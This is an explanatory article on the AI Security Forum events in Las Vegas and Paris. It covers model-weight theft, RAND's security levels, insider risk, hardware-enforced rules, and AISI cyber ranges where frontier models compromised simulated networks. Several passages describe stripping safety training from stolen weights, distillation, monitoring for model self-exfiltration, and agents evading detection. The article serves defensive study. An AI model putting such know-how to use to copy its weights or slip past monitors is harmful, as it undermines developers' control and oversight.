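# The AI Security Forum: Las Vegas 2024, Paris 2025 and the events that followed

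## What is the AI Security Forum, and what was on its programme in Las Vegas in 2024?

The AI Security Forum is a series of one-day events for people who work on protecting advanced AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. Researchers, engineers and policy staff apply for a place, and the organisers decide whom to invite. The series began as a half-day meeting in Las Vegas in August 2023. It took its present name for a second Las Vegas event on 8 August 2024, and moved to Paris for an event on 9 February 2025. On the forum's *About* page, the organisers describe their purpose as securing powerful AI models, "preventing catastrophes while accelerating scientific and economic progress".

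In both cities, the organisers scheduled the forum around a much larger gathering. Las Vegas hosts DEF CON, a security convention. Goldman's *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (2024) called it the largest annual gathering for "ethical" hackers, who look for software flaws before criminals can use them. The Paris edition fell on the eve of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of political leaders, companies and researchers that France hosted in February 2025. *The AI Security Landscape* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs, called the forum a satellite event of that summit.

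### What a thief would take

The forum deals mostly with frontier AI. RAND, a US policy research organisation, uses the term for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development, so a model falls behind the frontier within a year or two. Training such a model means adjusting the strengths of the connections in a very large network until its answers are good. The final strengths, stored as numbers, are called the model weights. In late 2023, the weights at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filled a single file of about a terabyte, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

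That file costs little to copy, yet it contains the results of all the computing time, data collection and algorithm improvements that went into the model. Whoever obtains it can use the full model for a tiny fraction of what the training cost. Customers ordinarily never get the weights. They send questions over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back answers, so the developer can filter answers, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. A thief with the file can run the model on other machines, where none of these controls apply. The developer also can't recall the stolen copy. A company can replace a leaked password, but changing the original weights doesn't affect a copy, and whoever holds the copy can make more.

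Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection once an attacker has the weights. Jeffrey Ladish, later one of the Las Vegas organisers, runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a February talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) described how Palisade removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

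People who build and study open models dispute how much any of this matters, and VentureBeat quoted several of them. Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued that security usually comes from letting anyone inspect a system. William Falcon of Lightning AI thought it was too late to worry about leaks, because good weights were already free to download. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton wrote that evidence of open models' marginal risk, the harm they add to what closed models and older technology already allow, "remains quite limited". Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, agreed that open models at the time were not the biggest danger.

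Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The critics wanted evidence that could come only from existing models, but the worry was about models nobody had built yet. In late 2023, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on protecting model weights, thought it plausible that models would have significant national security importance within two years.

### From the Existential InfoSec Forum to the AI Security Forum

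Hardly anyone worked on the problem at first. In 2022, Ladish recalled, Anthropic's security team was Ladish and one colleague, both part-time; by early 2024 it had a few dozen members. The first forum took place between those dates, and recruitment was a large part of its purpose. On 7 July 2023, in *Announcing the Existential InfoSec Forum*, calebp and van der Schoot (2023) invited people to a half-day event meant to strengthen the information security community working against existential catastrophe, meaning a disaster that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

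Wim van der Schoot ran the event on 10 August 2023 with support from the grant-making body EA Funds and the partner events team of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good. According to AI Security Forum's *X-InfoSec Forum '23* (2023) page, the venue was a short walk from DEF CON, but the event was not affiliated with it.

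The organisers wanted to attract security specialists who were already working on existential risk or considering a move into it, along with people from policy and national security. They also invited software engineers who might retrain within two years. The tentative schedule began at 2 p.m. with ninety minutes of keynotes, including Clinton's, followed by small groups on topics such as defence against nation-states and building a career in the field. Ladish later mentioned "about 100 people" at DEF CON, apparently referring to this event.

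A year later, the name no longer included the word "existential", but existential risk was still part of the reasoning. Rogers-Smith (2024), in *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24, a 1-day pre-DEFCON event*, presented the new forum as a continuation of the old one. Rogers-Smith wrote that there was a significant chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that would reshape society on a very large scale, within ten years. Securing such systems was "on the critical path to preventing a global catastrophe", according to the announcement, and it was unclear whether the work would be finished in time. The organisers hoped to speed it up by establishing common knowledge about the state of AI security and AI progress, bringing talent to the most pressing gaps, and fostering collaborations.

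The organisers modelled the guest list on that of the 2023 forum, which about 100 people attended. By Rogers-Smith's rough figures, 30 to 40 per cent of them came from AI companies and research organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another 20 to 25 per cent came from universities, 15 to 20 per cent from government agencies and think tanks, and about 15 per cent from other technology companies, including Microsoft and Intel. The remaining 10 to 15 per cent were independent researchers, consultants, and people from nonprofits and funders.

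That mixture fits an argument Ladish had made in February. Ladish guessed that keeping out the best state actors, attackers who work for a government and have its money and secret techniques, might cost a company about a third of its budget. A company that paid would fall behind competitors that did not, so the market alone would never produce enough security. Governments have the best attackers, whom a company would need to test its defences properly, and they know how to vet staff and catch spies. But technology companies have the best defensive engineers, and AI developers understand their own systems better than any agency does. Ladish concluded that the two sides had to work together, but admitted to having no clear plan for how, and worried about a government having exclusive control of so powerful a technology.

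### The announced programme for 8 August 2024

Ladish, Charlie Rogers-Smith, Jacob Lagerros and Caleb Parikh organised the 2024 event. According to the AI Security Forum (2024), Palisade Research and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, co-ran the event. The organisers planned for about 180 people and warned that space was short and that early applicants had a better chance. Applications closed on 20 July. The venue was an eight-minute drive from DEF CON's. Rogers-Smith described the date as the day before the convention, but the *DEF CON* (2024) page from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists convention registration as opening at 8 a.m. that day.

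Only the announced programme is publicly available, and the event may have run differently. The AI Security Forum's *Draft Schedule* (2024) includes a note from 7 August, the day before the event, saying that the current agenda was now in a conference app and differed from the draft. Under the AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy* (2024), the event was off the record, no journalists were expected, and nobody could quote an attendee in public reporting. Some sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The organisers also promised in the policy to record and publish selected sessions, with an opt-out for speakers, but no recordings from Las Vegas have been found.

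The organisers announced six core themes, as a tentative line-up and without explanation. In the field's ordinary usage they mean roughly this:

- AI IP security: keeping a developer's intellectual property, above all the weights, away from thieves.
- Cyber capability evaluations: measuring how well a model can hack.
- Cyber capability policy: deciding what companies and governments should do about the results.
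- Attacks on AI systems: manipulating a model or the software around it.
- Monitoring and protecting from self-exfiltration: stopping a model from copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.
- Threat models: working out who would attack, by what means and to what end.

Five of the six themes returned unchanged in Paris six months later. The sixth, AI IP security, was renamed "AI model weight security", which leaves out trade secrets such as training methods.

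Six keynote speakers appeared on the page, two of them under a shared title, with more to follow.

| Announced title | Speaker | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab security progress and challenges | Jason Clinton | Chief information security officer, Anthropic |
| Evaluating cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models | Mikel Rodriguez | Head of AI red teaming, Google DeepMind |
| Securing model weights report: Gaps and work to be done | Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav | Director of RAND's Meselson Center; chief executive of Pattern Labs |
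| Forecasting AGI developments and security implications | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Managing partner of the firm Situational Awareness LP |
| Hardware security challenges for compute governance | Tim Fist | Senior technology fellow, Institute for Progress |

The draft schedule gave the five keynotes one hour in total, an average of twelve minutes each. Registration opened at 10:00 and opening remarks began at 10:30, followed by two half-hour keynote blocks before lunch. The afternoon had four one-hour workshop slots, with half-hour breaks between them and plenty of time for one-to-one conversations alongside. Closing remarks were at 18:30 and dinner at 19:00, and the venue stayed open until midnight. With four hours of workshops and one of keynotes, the event was clearly meant for meeting people, which fits its stated aim of fostering collaborations.

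The AI Security Forum's *Workshops* list has three entries. David Haber of Lakera, a company that sells protection for AI applications, was to lead "Advancing AI Security with the World's Largest AI Red Team"; a red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points. Yarin Gal of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was to lead "Questions & Directions in Frontier Model Security". After their keynote, Nevo and Lahav were to ask participants to help rank the gaps and opportunities in the field. Of the three workshops, theirs best matched the organisers' aim of sending talent where it was most lacking.

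### Where four of the keynote speakers stood

Nevo and Lahav had a published report to present. Earlier writings, interviews and biographies give some idea of the other four's views in the summer of 2024, but these sources are not evidence of what anyone said on 8 August.

Clinton had joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first security chief, after more than a decade at Google, according to Databricks' *Jason Clinton* profile. He told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file with Claude's weights, and that the company worried less about losing valuable property than about the technology reaching people who would misuse it. He also expected AI to make software flaws so easy to find that within a year or two everyone would be installing security fixes daily. In *Frontier Model Security*, published in July 2023, Anthropic called for two-party control,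 under which no single person can act alone on a sensitive system. It also wanted governments to treat advanced AI as something like critical infrastructure, at first through voluntary arrangements and perhaps later by regulation.

Rodriguez's position is harder to determine because the AI Security Forum's *Speaker Bios* list gives only a job, and the announced session title names a line of work rather than a view. In that work, testers give a model increasingly difficult hacking tasks and record how far it gets, so that the developer learns before release what the model could do for an attacker.

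Aschenbrenner had the most public position of the four. A former member of OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI, he had published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, on 4 June 2024. In it he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level, "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) summarises his reasoning. Computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added another half, which together make a factor of ten each year, or ten thousand over four years. He also expected gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks, which he called "unhobbling". Four years had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student, and he expected a jump of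 the same size in the next few.

One chapter, which Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024) slides list as "Lock Down the Labs: Security for AGI", ties that forecast to the forum's subject. Ladish had cited RAND's suggestion that some of the research needed to withstand top state actors could take as long as five years. Counting from the summer of 2024, that would be 2029, two years after Aschenbrenner's date. If both estimates were right, the weights worth stealing would exist well before the means of protecting them. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published six days before the forum, argued that Aschenbrenner's claims of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny.

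The *Tim Fist* biography from CNAS, a Washington security think tank, describes his work on governing AI through computing hardware and an earlier post as head of strategy and governance at a company that made such hardware. Compute governance is based on the idea that large-scale training needs many specialised chips, which are easier to count and control than software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a workshop in August 2024, gives the example of chips that could report how much computing a training run had used without exposing the developer's secrets. The security challenge in Fist's title follows from this, because such a chip has to withstand tampering by its owner, who has physical access to it and may have good reason to cheat.

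### The move to Paris

The Paris edition took place at the Pavillon Royal on Sunday 9 February 2025, from 10 am to 7 pm, with drinks until midnight. Lagerros and Parikh were again organisers, this time with Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Vael Gates and Lindsay Murachver gave operational support. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which had run the Las Vegas event with Palisade Research, ran this one with FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit founded in 2022.

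The AI Security Forum (2025) advertised a Paris event for 150 people. In its recap a month later, *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), FAR.AI put attendance at around 200. There are recordings from Paris but not from Las Vegas, and FAR.AI lists sixteen sessions on an event page also titled *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025). The dates on that page are unreliable. The heading gives 10 February, eleven sessions are dated 8 February and five are dated 9 February, but FAR.AI's recap and the organisers' announcement both put the whole forum on the 9th.

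## What did the speakers say about protecting model weights and the hardware that runs them?

Much of what the Paris speakers said about security drew on *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. Two of its authors, Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), were due to present it in Las Vegas and based their Paris keynote on it. Speakers who discussed company promises and European rules also used the paper's five security levels.

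The report covers only the theft or imitation of weights. It identifies at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites press coverage of Meta in 2023 and of the French developer Mistral in 2024.

### How RAND built the five levels

The authors reviewed the literature and interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion), including fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They used this material to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. These range from exploiting outdated software, through bribery and tampering with suppliers' products, to a military takeover of a data centre. Most entries include a real attack as an example. For a few advanced methods, the authors relied on several experts who vouched for cases that never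 became public, so outsiders can't check them.

The paper then sorted attackers into five classes by resources. For each class and each method, experts estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Eight of the 38 methods got the lowest score, 1, for every attacker below the level of a capable state, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them.

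Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. A protective measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack method it blocks. Nevo said there were 167 recommended measures in total.

| Level | Attack the system should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
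| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
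| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the best of them | The most capable states, on the handful of targets they care about most |

The definitions of the first four levels describe a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but the definition of SL5 describes only one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

### What a move from SL3 to SL5 would involve

A company at SL3 keeps its model weights in a few central places, and staff can reach them only through restricted channels. In one arrangement the report suggests, researchers may run any code on the weights but may take out only one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, a dishonest researcher would need a thousand months, more than eighty years, to steal a one-terabyte model. An attacker who controlled all fifty accounts in the report's example would need twenty months. The report also warns that a compressed or partial copy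 might be good enough, and advises companies to assume an effective size of a tenth or less. At a tenth of the size, the same attacker would need two months, though the company's monitoring might detect the theft sooner.

At SL4, the company no longer relies on software to enforce such limits and uses hardware instead, such as cables that can't carry much data. Its security team grows from about two dozen people to about a hundred, at least ten of whom have direct experience with capable state attackers.

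At SL5, a company can store the weights in one of two ways. One is a network with no connection to the outside world, where several people must approve anything that leaves. The other is a sealed device, which would still have to be developed, that answers questions and allows limited further training but has no way to output the weights. The company also needs eight independent layers of defence, up from two at SL3, and each must hold even if all the others fail. Nobody may enter the data centre unsupervised. If the isolated system breaks down, engineers can't plug in outside equipment to repair it, even if customers are waiting.

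In 2024 the authors judged SL5 unachievable and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of their interviewees believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The SL5 list is therefore a rough compromise between experts, and completing it would not prove that a company is safe.

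Nevo thought the scale was just as useful to policymakers. An official without technical training can't assess a company's defences in detail, but can tell the company that it is at SL3 and should reach SL5, the level Nevo associated with keeping out China.

### Employees as a way in

SL2 does not cover insiders, although the report calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers them and puts them in the same class as criminal gangs, because defending against either requires a similar investment.

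A spy can recruit an employee without persuading them to betray their company. As RAND explains, a recruiter can pose as anyone and choose a cause to suit the target. For example, the recruiter may tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast that a small favour would help slow it down. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Other employees do damage by accident, through carelessness or poor security habits.

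The SL3 list's measures against malicious insiders include background checks for all staff and renewed screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. No more than twenty people should be able to copy the weights, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The paper also recommends that employees report worrying behaviour, citing a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed something before the arrest. That figure covers only employees who got caught, so it may overstate how often colleagues would notice. Some interviewees insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

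People are an even bigger problem when the secret is an idea, because an idea can leak in a conversation or a conference talk, while a terabyte file is hard to smuggle out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The experts in the study rated weaknesses in personnel and process as highly exploitable by every class of attacker, including amateurs. The paper's main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know the whole of anything important. The researchers expect this to disrupt daily work more than guarding the weights does.

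### The keynote in Paris

Lahav began with the link between security and safety, saying in the Pattern Labs keynote that "you can't be safe if you're not secure". Anyone who has a model's weights can remove many of its safeguards, as Palisade did with Llama 2. So even if a developer solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as its makers intend, a thief might strip the solution from a stolen copy. Security doesn't guarantee safety, though, since a well-guarded model can still be dangerous in its owner's hands.

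Lahav then listed organisations that had far more experience of defence than AI developers but had failed anyway. The Stuxnet malware reached the centrifuges of Iran's nuclear programme, hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) more than once, and attackers broke into Google and Microsoft. Several leading AI developers are essentially start-ups. They can't keep their product in an isolated facility, because they want customers all over the world to reach it through the internet.

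Lahav said that China directly employs over 100,000 attackers, and attributed the figure to people from the intelligence community whom the team had interviewed. The RAND report gives a higher figure, more than 175,000, which it says the FBI's director implied in testimony to Congress in 2023. Neither figure comes from a published count or indicates how many of these people would ever work on stealing AI.

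Nevo argued that states are often decades ahead of everyone else, citing the history of electromagnetic eavesdropping. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing. The researcher Wim van Eck described this publicly in 1985, but governments had used it since the Second World War, about four decades earlier. Nevo inferred that states probably have other methods today that outsiders don't know about.

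The RAND report's second case is differential cryptanalysis, a technique for attacking ciphers. IBM had found it by 1974, and the NSA already knew of it then, about fifteen years before academics discovered it in the late 1980s.

Two cases chosen because the lead was long can't show how long a typical lead is. Both also come from eavesdropping and codebreaking, the traditional work of intelligence agencies, and outsiders have since caught up a good deal. The RAND report mentions thousands of papers on this kind of eavesdropping, and an attack that needed only $3,000 of equipment. For undiscovered software flaws, it cites a median of five years between an attack developer's discovery and an outsider's. But many national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any estimate from open sources is probably too low. Defenders would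 be prudent to assume that states have some secret methods, but the evidence doesn't establish a general lead of decades.

Nevo's stronger argument was about an existing Chinese law, which requires organisations operating in the country to report newly found software flaws to the government quickly. Nevo said the state passes these flaws on to its own hackers. That would give China knowledge of more unpatched flaws than any single organisation could find, even without a secret scientific breakthrough.

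The speakers ended by announcing North Star, a project to identify the most important work in AI security for the next five years. They had collected ideas during a workshop at an earlier forum and in interviews with intelligence experts and AI company executives. One early priority was to work out how much SL3, SL4 and SL5 would cost and how much they would reduce productivity. Another was to agree on how good at hacking a model should be to trigger protective measures. Lahav hoped to publish the results within months.

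### Two warnings that the speakers said had come true

Nevo said that problems described in the RAND report had since appeared in real systems, and gave two examples from the preceding weeks.

One was distillation, in which someone sends a company's model a large number of questions through its public interface and trains a copycat model on the answers. According to Pattern Labs' transcript, Nevo said OpenAI had claimed the week before that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made its famous model this way. Nevo offered no further evidence, and OpenAI was accusing a competitor. Even if the accusation was correct, nobody had stolen a file. Isolating the weights gives little protection against distillation, because the attacker needs only the answers that the company sells. The RAND report recommends limiting how fast each account can query the model and monitoring for unusual patterns across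 many accounts. But it groups the account limits with measures from a young field, which it describes as less reliable than most of its advice.

The other example was a critical flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building on its Llama models. Nevo said it let attackers run their own code on the server that stores the weights. This fits the report's warning that machine-learning software is less secure than ordinary software, but Nevo didn't mention a theft. Meta gives Llama's weights away, so the danger was greater for users with private versions. The report's better example is Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use. Attackers had already exploited flaws in it to compromise models and steal computing power.

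### If-then commitments

Whether a company needs SL3 or SL5 depends on what its models can do. Under if-then commitments, a developer promises to adopt stated protections once a model reaches a stated capability. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, helped devise these commitments in 2023. Its policy director, Painter (2025), explained how they work in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, the developer would need strong evidence that the model refuses such requests and that nobody can steal the weights and train the refusals away. If a model could automate AI research itself, the developer might need security against states. A developer that can't meet these requirements stops advancing its models until it can.

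Painter liked that these promises avoid arguments about how fast AI will progress. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities are far off loses nothing by agreeing, because they expect the conditions never to be met. Painter had also seen companies hire more security staff once they realised that weak security could one day delay a new model. Up to twenty companies had signed such commitments, which began at an international AI summit in Seoul, and many had published policies. Painter said RAND's report had greatly influenced their security tiers.

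The promises are hardest to write for the highest tier, because experts dispute whether a company can keep out a determined state at all, or for how long. Staffing is another obstacle. Some companies build frontier models with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean stopping research and putting the entire team on security.

The "if" also has to be measurable. In early 2025, most developers argued that their models were safe because they weren't yet capable of serious harm, and Painter expected this to become harder to show. METR had designed research tasks that took experts eight hours, and models already did about as well as the experts had after two hours. Painter wanted outside experts to check companies' tests and developers to prepare for the day when they would have to admit that a model was dangerous and rely on controls instead.

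A developer that commits to limits may have competitors that don't. Early proposals included an exception for a developer that believes the risk from others is already intolerable and that stopping would only make things worse. It could continue, but would have to notify the authorities, call for state intervention and tell the public. Painter thought developers would quite likely feel pressure to break their own limits in this way. When a UK government representative in the audience asked what a company should realistically request at that point, Painter had no specific answer. This is a large gap, because the exception applies in the same emergency for which companies would want the strictest security. Painter hoped that faster progress on security would keep companies out of that position.

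### SL3 in the draft EU Code

European officials faced a similar choice about how much security to ask for. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, was helping to draft the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act as part of the working group on reducing risks. In *EU CoP's Security Focus*, Bengio (2025) told the forum that the drafters were asking developers to meet RAND's SL3 and that there had been some pushback.

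Bengio called SL3 a good compromise for now. He said that SL4 and SL5 would require new research, and that it was too early to enforce measures nobody yet knew how to carry out. He therefore wanted governments to invest heavily in that research, so that companies could reach those levels more easily later. Data centre security also worried him, but it fell outside the Code.

This position is hard to reconcile with the rest of the talk. Bengio urged the audience to secure the models of one, two or three years ahead rather than those of February 2025, and to plan for thieves seeking a military advantage. SL3 by definition doesn't cover state attackers. The compromise works only if the research on higher levels is finished before the models that need it arrive, and the Code couldn't require governments to fund that research.

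### Chips that prove what they are running

RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly wanted confidential computing. Encryption normally protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt data to work on it, and an administrator or intruder may then be able to read it. Mike Bursell, who runs the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology, described how it addresses this in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (2025). The processor decrypts data only inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operating system and administrators can't look into or change.

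A customer who rents such a machine still needs to know that the protection is switched on, and the owner's word isn't enough. Attestation deals with this in a few steps:

1. The chip computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the program and data in the protected area.
2. It signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia.
3. A separate service checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.
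4. If both are right, the customer knows which software is running and that the hardware is genuine.

Bursell proposed chaining these proofs together. A certificate from training would record which data and code went into a model, and a second one would show that the same model was answering questions. A user could then trace an answer back to the original data. The chain would expose later tampering, but it can't show whether the original data was sound, and a program with a security flaw can still get a valid certificate.

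In 2025, an audience member raised the main practical limit, which is that the largest models run on many chips at once. Bursell replied that standards for extending the protection across several chips were still in progress. RAND had noted in mid-2024 that confidential computing on AI chips was not ready for production and didn't protect against physical attacks. RAND also called for restricting the protected program so that it can output the model's answers but never the weights or their key.

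### Rules built into the hardware

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wanted chips to enforce rules as well as keep information secret. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, had proposed adding "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, to AI chips to help with international governance. Dalrymple, who works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, presented the idea in Paris.

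The design is meant to satisfy two parties that don't trust each other. The chips' owner must be certain that nobody can use the mechanism to spy on the owner's data or tamper with it. The governing authority must be able to block certain computations, even if the owner resists with secret help from a foreign government. Dalrymple (2025) explained in *flexHEG* that the authority could restrict the chips only under disclosed policies, so it would have no hidden off switch. It could update the rules perhaps every ten minutes, and the chips could receive updates over a one-way link without sending anything out.

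Such chips could keep a model's weights encrypted during a large training run and release them only after the model passed safety tests. They could also let a country run a shared model on its own machines, while preventing the country from retraining the model and the supplier from cutting off access.

Dalrymple divided the engineering into six parts: sensors to detect a break-in, noise to mask leaking signals, a mechanism that disables the chip after tampering, a secure processor that checks code against the rules, a receiver for rule updates, and encrypted links between chips. Some of these problems were still unsolved, and Dalrymple was most confident about software. Between 2013 and 2017, a US military research programme called HACMS had shown that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs and prove it mathematically, though such a proof covers only the properties the engineers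 specify. Extending this to the software that drives AI chips would take a great deal of work.

Protection against physical attacks was less certain. Dalrymple reasoned that any signal has to cross the device's surface and weakens with distance, so it should be possible to list every escape route and block each one with noise. Nevo's argument about secret state methods applies here, because a designer can't knowingly list a route that only an intelligence agency has discovered. Jacob Lagerros, one of the organisers, spoke about how data might leave machines with no network connection, according to FAR.AI's recap, *Paris AI Security Forum 2025*.

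Even a perfect chip would not settle who writes its rules. Dalrymple's design lets a group of authorities change the rules by an agreed majority, admit new members and permanently give up certain powers. Governments would have to agree on the group's first members and its powers before anyone could rely on the chips to enforce an agreement.

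## What did the Paris speakers say about attacks by AI systems and the misuse of them?

Most of the other Paris talks dealt with two dangers that remain even when a developer keeps its model's weights secret. Customers may misuse the model through its public interface, and the model itself may act in harmful ways. Much of the evidence at the time came from puzzles and laboratory demonstrations, but by the end of 2026 it also included harder tests and some real incidents.

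### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

Mahmoud Ghanem worked on cyber testing at the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute often gets a new model only shortly before release, so it wants tests that a computer can run and grade. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute first relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, a popular form of competition among hackers. The player connects to a server with a known type of weakness and looks for a hidden string of text, the flag. Grading only requires checking whether the string matches. Hundreds of people have tried the public puzzles, so testers can compare a model's results with theirs. But those people also post their solutions online, so a model may have seen them in training.

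Ghanem mainly complained that the puzzles leave out most of what makes a real attack hard. Many involve only Linux servers, so testers can learn little from a good score about attacks on the Windows machines in an ordinary office. The network is usually a handful of small virtual computers that can all connect to each other, with few false trails and little need for patient exploration. Exploration bores human players, but Ghanem thought it was probably where models would get stuck. The puzzle also ends once the player finds the flag, whereas a real thief still has to get the data out. Hardly any puzzles include good security monitoring, though Ghanem said an agent's ability to avoid getting caught was probably the first thing to check.

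A cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence skills, can include all of this. AISI planned to run many virtual machines with different operating systems on large servers, with firewalls between them. A document on one machine might reveal the layout of another part of the network, so an agent would have to explore, abandon dead ends and reuse what it had learned. To succeed, it might have to take control of simulated industrial equipment. Monitoring tools would show whether the agent had set off an alarm, and defenders could learn from the logs what an AI attacker looks like. Ghanem said that such attackers were rare or absent in the real world in early 2025.

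In AISI's ranges, the agent starts with access to one part of the network, because the team assumed that attackers have plenty of ways to get that far. Ghanem suggested that the people with the skills to build suitable ranges hadn't already done so because they were busy defending real networks.

In July 2026, AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

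### The result of December 2026

No model finished any of the ranges until April 2026, even though they had no defenders. That month, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in three of ten attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish a range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

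AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised it in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

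The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Turning the safeguards off makes sense when testing a model's full ability, since a thief with the weights could do the same. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation. Zero Energy shows that these models can find their own way through a hardened network, but not whether they can do it unnoticed, which was the skill Ghanem most wanted to measure.

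Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, also tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported a 39 per cent success rate on hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience.

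### Have attacks become cheaper?

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a five-minute talk in Paris, *Impact of Frontier AI in the Landscape of Cyber Security*. According to the transcript, Song (2025) said that greater AI capabilities could significantly reduce the cost of attacks, but that the models of the day helped mainly with social engineering (tricking people) and were still of limited use for attacking machines. FAR.AI's recap, *Paris AI Security Forum 2025*, makes a stronger claim, describing the talk as being about how frontier AI "is making cyberattacks cheaper and more effective".

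That limit didn't last long. By November, Song reported in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) that frontier models were finding previously unknown software flaws for "a few dollars". AISI tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

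Song's forecast about cost therefore looks right, at least for the technical part of an attack. The $50 spent on the Zero Energy run doesn't cover getting into the network, avoiding its defenders or defeating the model's safeguards.

Defenders can also use AI labour at low cost. Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, told the forum that the advantage was moving towards defenders, except in phishing and deepfakes. In *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Reiner (2025) expected that period to end fairly quickly. Song's November talk suggests why it might. Both sides can find flaws cheaply, but an attacker needs only one that works, while a defender has to fix them all. Hospitals take an average of 471 days to deploy fixes, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

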